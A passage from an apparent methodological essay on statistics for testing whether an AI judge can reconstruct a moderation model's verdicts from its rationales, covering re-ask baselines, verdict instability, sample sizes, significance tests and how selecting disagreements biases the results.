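Instability also weakens the comparison between the recovery rate and the loss rate, because even a judge that only wavers on close calls will show different rates in the two sets. Without reading a rationale, the judge in the running example would recover 25% and lose 2.8%. With the 1,000 posts, the figures would be 57% and 7.4%. A recovery rate far above the loss rate is therefore evidence about the rationales only after the re-ask rate is subtracted.

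### How often judges change their verdicts

With two options, the share of cases on which two askings give different verdicts, f, is E[2p(1 − p)]. Half of those changes are moves into agreement, so

r0 = f / (2d)

Published figures on how often a judge contradicts itself can therefore give a rough idea of the re-ask rate. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judges compare the answers of ten models with a fixed reference answer on 500 prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark. Each judge repeated every comparison ten times at temperature zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and setting it to zero should in principle give the same answer every time.

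For Gemini 2.5 Pro, two runs disagreed on 4.94% of comparisons on average. The instability was concentrated, since only 12.5% of comparisons ever changed, but on those about 40% of the pairs of runs disagreed. The next table puts the judges' rates into the formula for three illustrative disagreement rates:

| Judge | Verdicts that differ between two runs | r0 if d = 20% | r0 if d = 10% | r0 if d = 5% |
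|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | 9% | 18% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 12% | 25% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 13% | 26% | 52% |

Even if a judge gives the same verdict 95% of the time, about half of its disagreements with the producing model would disappear if it were asked again, assuming it disagrees on 5% of cases. The estimates may be slightly high because the judges could also declare a tie, and a change to or from a tie need not produce a match. Ayyagari found that most unstable comparisons split between only two verdicts, so the error should be small. Comparing two answers is a different task from applying a policy, so a platform's judge could be much more or less stable.

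Gemini changed individual verdicts between runs, but the changes cancelled out enough that all ten runs gave the same result for whether each model beat the reference overall.

Other recent measurements are mostly in the same range. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) ran 12 judges five times at temperature zero and found at least 95.54% agreement for every combination of judge and prompt. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared single runs of 14 judges with each judge's majority verdict. The single runs matched the majority on 95.7% to 99.5% of items in MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and on 91.9% to 98.9% in a second benchmark, JudgeBench. GPT-5.4 matched its majority verdict about 96.5% of the time on both benchmarks.

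Verdicts are less stable at higher temperatures and when the answers are close in quality. *The Coin Flip Judge?* repeated comparisons of 29 closely matched pairs of answers 50 times each at a temperature of 1 and found that 13.6% of runs went against the majority. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports much lower reliability, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance. On MT-Bench, Llama 3.1 had an alpha of 0.265 over three runs and DeepSeek-R1 had 0.507, whereas all 14 judges in *Reliability without Validity* scored above 0.9 on that benchmark. The two studies used different judges, and differences in the scoring procedure may also have contributed to the gap. Because results vary this much, researchers can't safely borrow a re-ask rate from another study.

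### Asking again

The most direct remedy is a *re-ask arm*, in which the researchers send the original request again for every case in the disagreement set and subtract the match rate from the recovery rate. This takes 200 extra requests in the running example. Asking several times per case would give a steadier estimate.

The judge should be given the original request again, word for word, in a new conversation. A follow-up such as "Are you sure?" suggests that the first answer was wrong, so the model may change its answer for that reason. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), that question alone led models to change 4% to 11% of their answers. Other follow-ups can discourage changes. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) told models to answer again briefly and not to change their answer unless they were sure it was wrong, and the models corrected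 almost none of their mistakes.

Sending identical requests can make a judge look more stable than it is, because a provider may store an answer and return it again. Ayyagari could not rule out that this happened occasionally, and suggests adding a short meaningless string to each request.

A blind forecast also asks the model a second time, so some of its correct answers will come from unstable verdicts. Subtracting the forecast's success rate therefore already removes some of this noise, and subtracting the re-ask rate as well would remove that part twice.

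Keeping only the cases where the judge has disagreed twice would lower the re-ask rate only from 57% to 50%. In the invented set of 1,000 posts, this filter would discard more than half the disagreements and leave about 50 cases. Nearly all of these would be toss-ups, and the judge would match the producing model on half of them at a third asking.

Two disagreements from the judge are better evidence when its verdicts are mostly stable. Tran took 81 factual questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly twice. Asking three more times in the same conversation corrected two of the answers, and starting a new conversation corrected none. Telling the model the correct answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing. These were open questions, so the model was unlikely to reach a correct answer by chance. A judge choosing between "violates" and "does not" has only one other answer, so its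 verdict probably changes more easily.

### Majority verdicts and separate samples

Researchers can ask the judge for its independent verdict several times and use the most common answer. This works well when the judge usually, but not always, gives the same verdict on a case. If the judge matches the producing model 90% of the time, a single answer puts the case in the disagreement set one time in ten. A majority of 11 answers would do so about three times in 10,000.

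Taking the majority of repeated answers doesn't help with true toss-ups, because the majority of 11 coin flips is as random as a single flip. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, 11 answers were enough on average for a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50. For the 15 least stable questions, it took 15 answers to reach even 90%.

Voting also adds little when a judge rarely changes its answer. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) tested three GPT models and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and found that repeated scores agreed too closely for combining them to help much. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, warns that repetition makes a score more precise without correcting the judge's bias. That bias matters for accurate grading, but building the disagreement set only requires knowing the judge's usual verdict, whether or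 not it is right.

With a majority verdict, you can also find disagreements that you would miss with a single answer. In Cacioli's comparison, 42% of the questions on which the two Llama versions reliably differed showed no change when each version answered once at temperature zero. A quarter of the changes that did appear in those single answers were not reliable.

Even with a majority verdict, the re-ask rate isn't zero. If the judge matches the producing model on a post 40% of the time, the post belongs in the disagreement set because the judge usually disagrees. But a single reconstruction would still be right 40% of the time if the rationale had no effect. Researchers still need a baseline, which they have to estimate from answers they didn't use to select the cases.

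Computing the baseline from the same answers used to select the cases makes it too low. If the judge answers a toss-up case three times, the case enters the disagreement set when at least two answers differ from the producing model's verdict. In the selected cases, at most one of the three answers matches, and the average match rate is 25%. A fresh answer would match 50% of the time, so half of the matches caused by noise would be credited to the rationale. Taking the baseline from a fourth answer avoids this. With a single independent verdict the error is even larger, because that verdict never matches in the selected cases and the baseline would be zero.

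### What deterministic decoding leaves

Setting the temperature to zero makes verdicts more stable, but how much depends on the judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, it cut the share of runs that went against the majority from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, using a temperature of 0.7 accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated scores, depending on the judge. Some of the remaining variation may come from how providers run their models, such as rounding differences when a server processes many requests together, but Ayyagari did not test this.

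Xu and Wu (2026) report in *What Aggregate Scores Miss* that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do not accept a temperature setting. They sent each question 50 times to estimate how often each model would get it right.

Even a perfectly repeatable judge can have accidental verdicts. If the judge gives both verdicts on a post nearly equal probability, zero temperature makes it return the slightly likelier one every time. The re-ask rate is then zero, but a small change in the prompt could still change the verdict, and the reconstruction request always differs from the original one. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 14 judges in *Reliability without Validity*, matching its own majority verdict on 99.5% of MT-Bench items. Yet swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict on 18.9% of MT-Bench items and 36.7% of JudgeBench items.

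Researchers using deterministic decoding should therefore repeat the request in several equivalent wordings. Replacing the rationale with generic text can also reveal unstable verdicts.

### When the producing model is unstable

The producing model's verdict also comes from a single run. If the model would choose "violates" for the post about the bus only 60% of the time, the judge may disagree with the recorded verdict but agree with the one from the next run. Some disagreements therefore occur only because the producing model's verdict varies between runs. The re-ask rate does not measure this variation, because only the judge is asked again.

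How much this matters depends on what the judge has to predict. Mayne and colleagues had predictors predict a model's answers to altered questions. If the model answers a question inconsistently, no explanation can make its answer fully predictable. To measure this limit, they ran two models repeatedly on the altered questions and calculated the score of an imaginary *oracle* that always predicts each model's most common answer to each question.

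For Qwen3-32B, the oracle's normalised gain was 77.8%, while real predictors with explanations reached 35.6%. For gemma-3-27B-it, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Without explanations, predictors were right about 71% of the time for both models, so the oracle's gains correspond to accuracies of roughly 94% and 97%. Instability accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and about a seventh of Gemma's. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most of the unfaithfulness they measured has other causes.

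In verdict reconstruction, the judge has to name the verdict that the producing model wrote the rationale for, so the judge could recover every verdict even if the producing model had chosen each one at random. A high recovery rate therefore doesn't show that the producing model would decide the same way again. The rationale is also unlikely to reveal that a verdict was unstable. Mayne and colleagues argue that a perfectly faithful model would mention its uncertainty in its explanation, but report that they never saw this happen.

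Researchers could run the producing model several times on each case to see which of its verdicts are stable, and report the recovery rate separately for those. They should still pair each rationale with the verdict from the same run, not the majority verdict.

Repeated runs matter even more when researchers alter a case to test whether a stated reason determined the verdict. If the producing model removes the original post but keeps the altered one, either the alteration or chance may explain the change. The example in which GPT-5.2 reversed its choice after the men and women were swapped has this weakness, because each model answered each question only once in the main experiment. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Running both versions several times would show whether the alteration changes the verdict more often than repetition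 alone does.

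## How few cases remain

Only disagreements count towards the recovery rate, so a test on N cases with disagreement rate d has an effective sample of about d × N. In the running example, 2,000 posts with a disagreement rate of 10% leave 200 cases, and the judge recovered 130 of them. The 95% confidence interval around that 65% recovery rate runs from about 58% to 71%. The judge's accuracy over all 2,000 posts is 94.7%, with an interval of only about one point either way.

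The interval for the recovery rate is a *Wilson interval*, which is more reliable than the simplest textbook formula when samples are small or rates are close to 0% or 100%. With n disagreements and z = 1.96, its two ends are

[r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

If the platform had tested 200 posts instead of 2,000, it would have had about 20 disagreements. Recovering 13 of them would also give 65%, but the interval would run from 43% to 82%.

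For planning, a simpler formula is close enough. To estimate r to within w either way, researchers need about

n = z² × r(1 − r) ÷ w²

An interval of five points either side of 65% takes about 350 disagreements. Getting that many takes about 3,500 cases if the disagreement rate is 10%, and about 11,700 if it is 3%. Halving the width takes four times as many cases.

Comparisons need more still. Suppose the judge would recover 60% of one producing model's verdicts and 70% of another's. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, treating the two disagreement sets as independent groups, researchers need

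(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ 0.1²

or about 350 disagreements with each model.

The researchers seldom know d in advance, and a small pilot gives only a rough estimate. If they find 15 disagreements in 500 posts, they would estimate d at 3%, with an interval from 1.8% to 4.9%, so they might need anywhere from 7,000 to 19,000 posts to find 350 disagreements. They can more easily set a target number of disagreements and collect independent verdicts until they reach it. This doesn't bias the recovery rate, as long as nobody looks at the reconstructions before deciding when to stop.

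### Several rationales for one case

Researchers could try to enlarge a small disagreement set by collecting several rationales for each verdict. With 40 disagreements and five rationales for each, the judge makes 200 reconstructions, but these provide less evidence than 200 separate cases would. For example, if the judge strongly tends to rule against removing posts by people who report abuse, it may fail to reconstruct the verdict on the bus post from any of the five rationales, and the last four failures would add little to the first.

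The usual correction depends on ρ, the correlation between outcomes on the same case. For m rationales per case,

effective sample = number of reconstructions ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.6, the 200 reconstructions are worth about 59 independent cases. The interval around 65% is then about 12 points either way, compared with 7 if all 200 were independent. Even an unlimited number of rationales for the same 40 posts would be worth only about 67 independent cases (40 ÷ 0.6). Extra rationales help measure how much recovery depends on the wording, but they can't show how the judge would do on other posts.

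The same problem arises when several judges read the same case, or when the pool contains many copies of one post. Researchers can allow for it with a *clustered bootstrap*. They repeatedly draw a sample of cases, keeping all the reconstructions of a case together, and measure how much the recovery rate varies between samples.

### Testing against the right baseline

When the judge answers the same cases under two conditions, *McNemar's test* can check whether the difference is more than chance. It uses only the cases on which the two results differ. Let b be the number of cases the judge gets right only with the rationale, and c the number it gets right only without. If rationales made no difference, each of these cases would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

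(b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. When b + c is small, researchers should calculate the exact coin-toss probability instead.

In the running example, the judge matched the producing model on 50 of the 200 disagreements when asked again, and on 130 with the rationale. Suppose the results overlapped like this:

| | Correct with the rationale | Wrong with the rationale | Total |
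|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when asked again | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Wrong when asked again | 85 | 65 | 150 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

Here b is 85 and c is 5, so the statistic is 80² ÷ 90, or about 71, far larger than chance would explain. The rationales' effect is 40 percentage points, with an interval of about 33 to 47.

Showing that rationales have some effect can take far fewer cases than measuring the size of that effect. With 20 disagreements, b = 9 and c = 1, a split at least this uneven would have an exact probability of about 2% if rationales had no effect. The estimated effect is again 40 points, but the interval is roughly 14 to 66.

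The recovery rate r should be compared with r0, the rate the judge achieves when asked again without a rationale, rather than with its first verdict. On disagreement cases, the first verdict never matches by construction, so c is always zero. Six recoveries out of 200 would then be "significant", with a p of about 0.03, even though a 3% recovery rate is far below r0. The 50 matches the judge produces without any rationale would easily pass the same test. Testing r against zero therefore shows only that the judge sometimes changes its answer.

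The first verdict is a fair baseline over all 2,000 posts. The test compares the 130 recoveries with the 36 losses, which gives a statistic of about 53.

Pairing also lets some comparisons reach the same precision with fewer cases. In the earlier hypothetical, the judge recovered 130 verdicts from full rationales and 96 after researchers removed the conclusions. If removing the conclusions turned 40 successes into failures and 6 failures into successes, the 17-point difference would have a margin of error of about 6 points. With two separate groups of 200, the margin would be nearly 10. Pairing is possible here because both conditions use the same verdicts and therefore the same disagreement set, but the disagreement sets of two different producing models will only partly overlap.

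### How often two models disagree

The disagreement rate depends on how accurate the two models are and how far their mistakes overlap. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, note that two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if they err independently. Their measure of similarity, written here as κ, allows for this:

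κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

It is 0 if two models agree only as often as their accuracies imply, and 1 if they always agree. Goel and colleagues calculate agreement from the probabilities that models give to each option, but the formula also works with plain verdicts. Rearranging it gives

d = (1 − κ) × (disagreement rate if errors were independent)

The next table applies this to two equally accurate models choosing between two options. The value of 0.5 for κ is only illustrative.

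| Accuracy of each model | d if errors are independent | d if κ = 0.5 | Posts needed for 350 disagreements if κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32% | 16% | 2,200 |
| 90% | 18% | 9% | 3,900 |
| 95% | 9.5% | 4.8% | 7,400 |
| 98% | 3.9% | 2.0% | 17,900 |

Goel and colleagues also found that κ tends to be higher among more capable models. Disagreements therefore become rarer as models improve, because each model makes fewer mistakes and shares more of the remaining ones with other models.

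*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. On HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies agreed on about 69% of questions, so the disagreement rate d was about 31%. According to the paper's regression, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree on about 86%, which lowers d to 14%. On the Hugging Face questions, which were harder and mostly had ten options, models of average accuracy agreed only 48% of the time.

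Two models that are both wrong can still disagree if a question has more than two options. But when two models were both wrong on HELM, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. This rate was higher for more accurate models. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones would probably disagree less on the same questions.

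*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also reports heavily shared errors: models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This overlap could arise because the models are alike or because one wrong option is tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tries to separate the two explanations on a set of difficult science questions. It compares how often two models share a wrong answer with how often they would be expected to, given their error rates and how often other models' wrong answers coincide on the same question. It also runs each model five times, so the result doesn't depend on a single unstable answer.

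These studies used exam questions with known answers. Policy verdicts may produce more disagreement, since reasonable moderators differ over many posts. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) is a closer comparison. In it, 16 models used written rubrics to review 2,904 records of AI coding sessions. The researchers had inserted faults such as exposed passwords, and the models rated their severity from 1 to 10. Better models agreed more with each other, even across companies. The scores of Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had a rank correlation of 0.93, while no model's correlation with the reference scores was above 0.90.

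### Stronger judges leave less to recover

Mayne and colleagues' results for individual predictors show how the supply of usable cases shrinks as the observer improves:

| Predictor | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Gain in points | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 11.9 | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 | 33% |
| gemma-3-27B-it | 68.2% | 79.5% | 11.3 | 36% |
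| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 5.2 | 24% |
| gemini-3-flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 4.8 | 23% |

Without an explanation, Qwen3-32B gets 350 of 1,000 forecasts wrong and gemini-3-flash gets 206 wrong. Mayne and colleagues attribute the smaller gains of stronger predictors to their higher starting accuracy, which leaves less room for improvement. That can't be the only reason, because the normalised gain also falls. Their remaining errors may be harder to correct, partly because the model being predicted answers some of those questions inconsistently.

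The published intervals for these accuracies, about 0.3 points either way for the first three predictors, are probably too narrow. Their width would be about right if all 122,000 predictions were independent, but the predictions came from 7,000 pairs of questions, each put to up to 18 models. Even much wider intervals would still clearly separate the stronger predictors from the weaker ones. The predictors also made their blind forecasts after seeing the model's answer to a related question, so their error rates don't estimate d for policy verdicts.

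### An advice study that lost its power

In *Why not both?* (Papantonis and Belle, 2023), 112 people predicted whether someone earned more than $100,000 a year, before and after seeing an AI's prediction. When the AI disagreed with them, people who saw only its prediction switched to its answer 50% of the time. The rate was 37% in a second group that also saw the AI's confidence, 45% in a third that saw its confidence and its past accuracy for each answer, and 34% in a fourth that saw all of this plus explanations.

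None of the differences was significant. Papantonis and Belle report that keeping only the initial disagreements greatly reduced their statistical power, so they described the patterns instead. Each group had about 28 people who made 16 predictions each, or about 448 predictions per group. People and AI were both right about 75% of the time, so if their errors were independent, they would have disagreed on about 170 of those predictions.

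With 170 independent cases in each group, a gap between 50% and 34% would have been significant. But each person supplied about six cases, and people differ in how readily they switch, so the effective sample was smaller. Papantonis and Belle also split each group by the person's confidence, the AI's confidence and the AI's answer, which would leave about 20 disagreements in each cell. Cells of this size produced one of their more striking contrasts, a switching rate of 89% in one group and 60% in another. They say further studies are needed to confirm it.

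### Finding more disagreements

The simplest remedy is to screen a larger pool. Researchers need only an independent verdict to tell whether a case is a disagreement, so they can leave the rationales until later. At a disagreement rate of 3%, they need about 11,700 independent verdicts to find 350 disagreements, and most of the money goes on this screening. They then need only 350 reconstructions, 350 re-asks and a sample of agreement cases.

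A cheaper model can do the first pass, with the judge giving its own verdict only where that model disagrees with the producing model. Apollo Research paid about $0.04 per grade for Gemini 3 Flash and $0.42 for Claude Opus 4.8. Those prices are for long coding sessions, and a short post would cost far less, but the ratio is useful. Suppose a platform has 12,000 posts, and Opus would disagree with the producing model on 360. Flash disagrees on 960 posts, which include 240 of the 360:

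| | Opus judges every post | Flash screens first |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at Apollo's prices | $5,040 | $883 |
| Disagreements found | 360 | 240 |
| Cost per disagreement | $14.00 | $3.68 |

Screening misses 120 disagreements. In every disagreement it does find, two models oppose the producing model, so these cases may not be typical. To correct for this, the researchers can have Opus judge a random tenth of the posts that the screen did not flag. This costs another $464 and should find about 12 of the 120 missed disagreements, each of which then counts ten times in the recovery rate.

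Oversampling works on the same principle. If researchers know which kinds of post cause disagreements, they can sample more of those and weight the results to correct for the imbalance. Suppose a pool of 20,000 posts contains 2,000 that quote or reclaim slurs, and the disagreement rate is 20% for those and 2% for the rest. A random sample of 3,000 would contain about 114 disagreements. Drawing 1,500 posts from each group would instead give 300 and 30, a total of 330, which is almost three times as many for the same number of requests.

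The drawback is that the 30 ordinary disagreements must represent nearly half of those in the pool. If the judge recovers 60% of the slur disagreements and 80% of the others, the unweighted recovery rate is 62%, but weighting each group by its share of the pool gives 69%. The interval for the weighted rate is about 7.6 points either way, only slightly narrower than the 8.5 points from the random sample. Oversampling is much more useful for estimating the rate on slur posts, where 300 disagreements give an interval of about 5.5 points. It barely improves the overall estimate unless the ordinary posts also supply enough disagreements. Scores from balanced tests like those of Poché and colleagues need the same weighting before anyone can apply them to a natural mix of cases.

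Choosing a judge from another model family may help less than expected. In Kim and colleagues' regressions, coming from the same company raised two models' agreement by only 1.2 percentage points on HELM, but by 5.3 points on the Hugging Face questions, where sharing an architecture added another 6.0. Three of Poché and colleagues' simulators came from three different companies and still agreed on about 85% of their predictions. Apollo Research found a clearer family effect. Models' errors relative to the reference scores correlated at up to 0.78 within the Claude family and 0.76 within the GPT family, but the Gemini models showed no comparable pattern.

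Trying a judge from a different model family takes little work beyond collecting a new set of independent verdicts, but it may produce few extra disagreements. A weaker judge will produce more, but many will be its own mistakes, and it may be worse at reading rationales. Using several judges increases the total, but each must give its own independent verdicts and reconstructions, and a post that appears in more than one judge's disagreement set is still only one case.

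The last option is to test on contested material. Poché and colleagues also recommend this, suggesting unfamiliar or semantically difficult tasks. In one of Apollo Research's examples, a coding agent saved a website token in a configuration file. The token was public by design, and the models' severity scores ranged from 1 to 8. If material like this raises the disagreement rate to 30%, about 1,200 cases yield 350 disagreements. Someone has to find or write those cases, and the recovery rate applies only to material of that kind.

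Contested cases are also more likely to be toss-ups, so asking the judge again without a rationale will resolve more of them. If the re-ask rate rises from 25% to 40%, a recovery rate of 65% means an effect of 25 points instead of 40. Measuring the smaller effect with the same relative precision takes roughly two and a half times as many disagreements, which cancels most of the advantage contested cases have over ordinary posts with a disagreement rate of 10%.

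## Which cases disagreement selects

Even if researchers draw posts at random, the disagreement set will contain a higher proportion of mistakes by either model, and of posts that reasonable moderators would argue about, than the platform's posts overall.

In the running example of 2,000 posts, suppose that the producing model's verdict is wrong on 8%, the judge's independent verdict is wrong on 4%, and both are wrong on 1%. With only two options, the models disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

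| | Judge right | Judge wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing model right | 1,780 | 60 | 1,840 |
| Producing model wrong | 140 | 20 | 160 |
| Total | 1,920 | 80 | 2,000 |

The disagreement set consists of the 140 posts that only the producing model got wrong and the 60 that only the judge got wrong. It includes 140 of the producing model's 160 mistaken verdicts but only 60 of its 1,840 correct ones, or about 3%. The producing model's mistakes make up 70% of the set, compared with 8% of all posts, so the recovery rate is mostly evidence about rationales for mistaken verdicts.

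The remaining 20 mistakes fall in the agreement set because the judge made them too, so the recovery rate excludes them. If the platform uses the judge to check the producing model's work, the judge is least likely to catch these mistakes.

The mix depends on the judge as well as the producing model. If the producing model is wrong on a share a of posts, the judge on b, and both on c, then

share of disagreements that are producing-model errors = (a − c) ÷ (a + b − 2c)

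If the platform switches to a better judge that is wrong on only 20 posts, 10 of which the producing model also gets wrong, the disagreement set shrinks to 160 posts. The producing model is wrong on 150 of them (94%). With a perfect judge, the set would be a list of the producing model's mistakes.

### Ambiguous posts, different standards and wrong labels

These counts assume that every post has one right verdict, but some don't. Two careful moderators could disagree about whether a podcast host who reads out a slur from a court transcript is doing journalism. Two models are more likely to disagree on such a post than on a clear one, partly because either may change its verdict by chance.

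Other disagreements arise because the models apply different standards. Two models that disagree about the post about the bus, for example, would probably disagree in the same way on every post in which someone reports abuse. If the platform has many such posts, they could make up much of the disagreement set, and the recovery rate would depend heavily on how well the rationales explain that one difference.

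Researchers need a reference label for each post, usually from a human moderator, to tell whether a disagreement comes from a producing-model error or a judge error. Some of these labels will be wrong, and when there are only two possible labels, a wrong one attributes the error to the wrong model. If 10% of the labels in the disagreement set are wrong, 14 of the 140 producing-model errors will look like judge errors, and 6 of the 60 judge errors will look like producing-model errors. Any difference in recovery between the two groups will then seem smaller than it is.

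Wrong labels are probably more common among disagreements than elsewhere, because posts that two models judge differently may also mislead people. Such labels do turn up among apparent errors. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) studied 400 images that a classifier had supposedly mislabelled and put 17 of them in a category for images whose reference label might be wrong.

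Medical laboratories face a similar problem when they compare two tests. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) points out that two tests can agree and both be wrong, and that a disagreement doesn't show which one is right. In discrepant analysis, laboratories retest only the specimens on which the two tests disagree and use the results to recalculate accuracy. Hadgu (2000), in *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method*, endorsed an earlier critic's conclusion that the practice is inherently biased.

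In the running example, if the platform had people check only the 200 disagreements and assumed that the models were right wherever they agreed, it would put their error rates at 7% and 3% instead of 8% and 4%. As one solution, the FDA suggests checking all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, then adjusting for the sampling. Checking 300 of the 1,800 agreements should turn up about 3 of the 20 shared errors, and each would count as six. This would show that shared errors exist but give only a rough estimate of their number.

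### Whether rationales for mistakes are harder to read

A rationale for a mistaken verdict may be harder to use because the judge has to follow it to a conclusion the judge has good reason to reject. People have a similar difficulty, which psychologists call *belief bias*. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) give a standard example in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*. If no animals can fly, it validly follows that no cats can fly and that no birds can fly, but people are more likely to call the argument about birds invalid.

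Every rationale in the disagreement set supports a verdict that the judge did not give. When the judge was wrong, the rationale can point to something it missed, such as a line showing that the post is a newspaper report, and the judge can check this against the post. When the producing model was wrong, the rationale may rest on a claim that the post contradicts, and the judge may then return to its own reading.

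A mistake can make it easier to infer the verdict from a rationale. If the producing model writes that a user's surname is a banned slur, the judge can identify the error and the verdict that must have followed. A correct verdict on a borderline post may be harder to infer if the rationale weighs both sides and barely hints at the result.

Shen and Huang tested explanations only on mistakes. They showed 150 online workers an image and its correct label, told them that a classifier had got it wrong, and asked them to pick the classifier's answer from five labels. Some workers also saw maps of the parts of the image that had mattered most to the classifier. The maps made people's guesses worse. Accuracy fell from 81% to 73% in one experiment and from 73% to 63% in a second, more tightly controlled one. The second experiment's results varied with the kind of error:

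| Probable cause of the classifier's error | Images | Accuracy without maps | Accuracy with maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| It looked at only part of the object | 44 | 52% | 57% |
| It named another object in the image | 20 | 71% | 74% |
| It confused two similar-looking things | 112 | 84% | 66% |
| It relied on the background | 18 | 59% | 41% |
| The reference label was wrong | 6 | 77% | 67% |
| All images | 200 | 73% | 63% |

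More than half of the images showed similar-looking things, and these images account for most of the overall fall. The first two kinds of error each showed a small rise that was not statistically significant, so a sample containing only those errors would have shown a small rise. The overall result therefore depended largely on the sample's composition.

Shen and Huang suggest that the methods for drawing the maps may work poorly on images that the classifier gets wrong. They did not test correct predictions, so their experiment cannot show whether explanations are worse for mistakes. Results may also differ for written rationales, because a map contains no reasons. Researchers have to measure whether mistaken verdicts are harder to recover for their own models.

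### From the selected posts to the rest

Selecting only disagreements doesn't by itself invalidate the measurement. The judge gives its own verdict before it sees the rationale, so its response to the rationale can't affect which posts are selected. A drug trial that enrols only people with high blood pressure can still measure the drug's effect on those people if it has a control group. Similarly, the 40-point difference between the recovery rate and the re-ask rate can be a sound estimate of the rationale's effect for the 200 selected posts.

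If researchers instead selected posts by the reconstruction, keeping only the disagreements on which the judge changed its answer, every remaining case would be a success, because there are only two options.

The drug trial doesn't show what the drug would do for people with normal blood pressure, and the 40-point effect may not hold for the other 1,800 posts. An experiment by González and colleagues shows how much results can change when a model stops behaving as readers expect. In it, 123 people read a question and a passage, then predicted which words in the passage a model would pick as the answer. Some participants saw the ten words that had most influenced the model, as measured by either simple gradients or integrated gradients.

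One of the models had learned to answer the questions and was usually right. The researchers had trained the other to follow an odd rule, picking the first place in the passage where the question's last word appeared. These were the shares of predictions that matched each model's answer:

| Highlighted words | Usually accurate model | Model with the odd rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 16% |
| Simple gradients | 79% | 69% |
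| Integrated gradients | 84% | 58% |

Integrated gradients did better for the model that usually gave the answer people would expect, and simple gradients did better for the model that usually didn't. The 11-point gap for the second model was statistically significant. A researcher who tested only one of the models could have recommended the wrong method for the other. The experiment compared two models rather than two kinds of case from one model, but the difference resembles that between agreement and disagreement cases. The style of rationale that works best on disagreements might therefore not be the best for posts where the judge already agrees.

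### Comparing scores from different sets

Two producing models tested with the same judge will usually have different disagreement sets, and so will two versions of one model. In the running example, suppose a second producing model, B, sorts the same 2,000 posts and gets only 40 wrong, 10 of which the judge also gets wrong. B's disagreement set then contains 30 of its own errors and 70 of the judge's.

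Now replace the 130 recoveries assumed so far with a simple rule. Whichever model wrote the rationale, the judge recovers 50% of the verdicts that are producing-model errors and 80% of those where the judge was wrong:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Producing-model errors in the set | 140 | 30 |
| Judge errors in the set | 60 | 70 |
| Verdicts recovered | 70 + 48 = 118 | 15 + 56 = 71 |
| Recovery rate | 59% | 71% |

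B scores 12 points higher, although the two models' rationales are equally good for each kind of post. If the researchers treated the two sets as independent samples, the gap would be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.04), and a larger sample would make them more confident in the wrong conclusion. A new version of A that made fewer mistakes could also get a higher recovery rate without better rationales.

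Mayne and colleagues found something similar in an additional test of the six Qwen 3 models. The baseline predictors usually also saw the model's answer to the original question, but in this test they saw only the altered question. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, then had the largest gain.

With the standard baseline, the same model's normalised gain was 11.0%, the lowest of all 18 models. Its explanations were also unusually misleading. In 15.1% of cases, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation, compared with 7.4% for the largest Qwen model.

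Mayne and colleagues attribute the reversal to the odd behaviour of Qwen3-0.6B, which gave nearly the same answer to every question in a dataset. This made it the model least like the predictors. Predictors therefore had low accuracy when they had no information about it, and they could learn a lot from seeing just one of its answers. Normalising did not correct for this, since Qwen3-0.6B also had the largest normalised gain.

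A producing model that removes nearly everything could benefit in the same way. Most of its disagreements with the judge would be over harmless posts, and a small sign that the model is strict might be enough for the judge to answer "violates".

### Making the scores comparable

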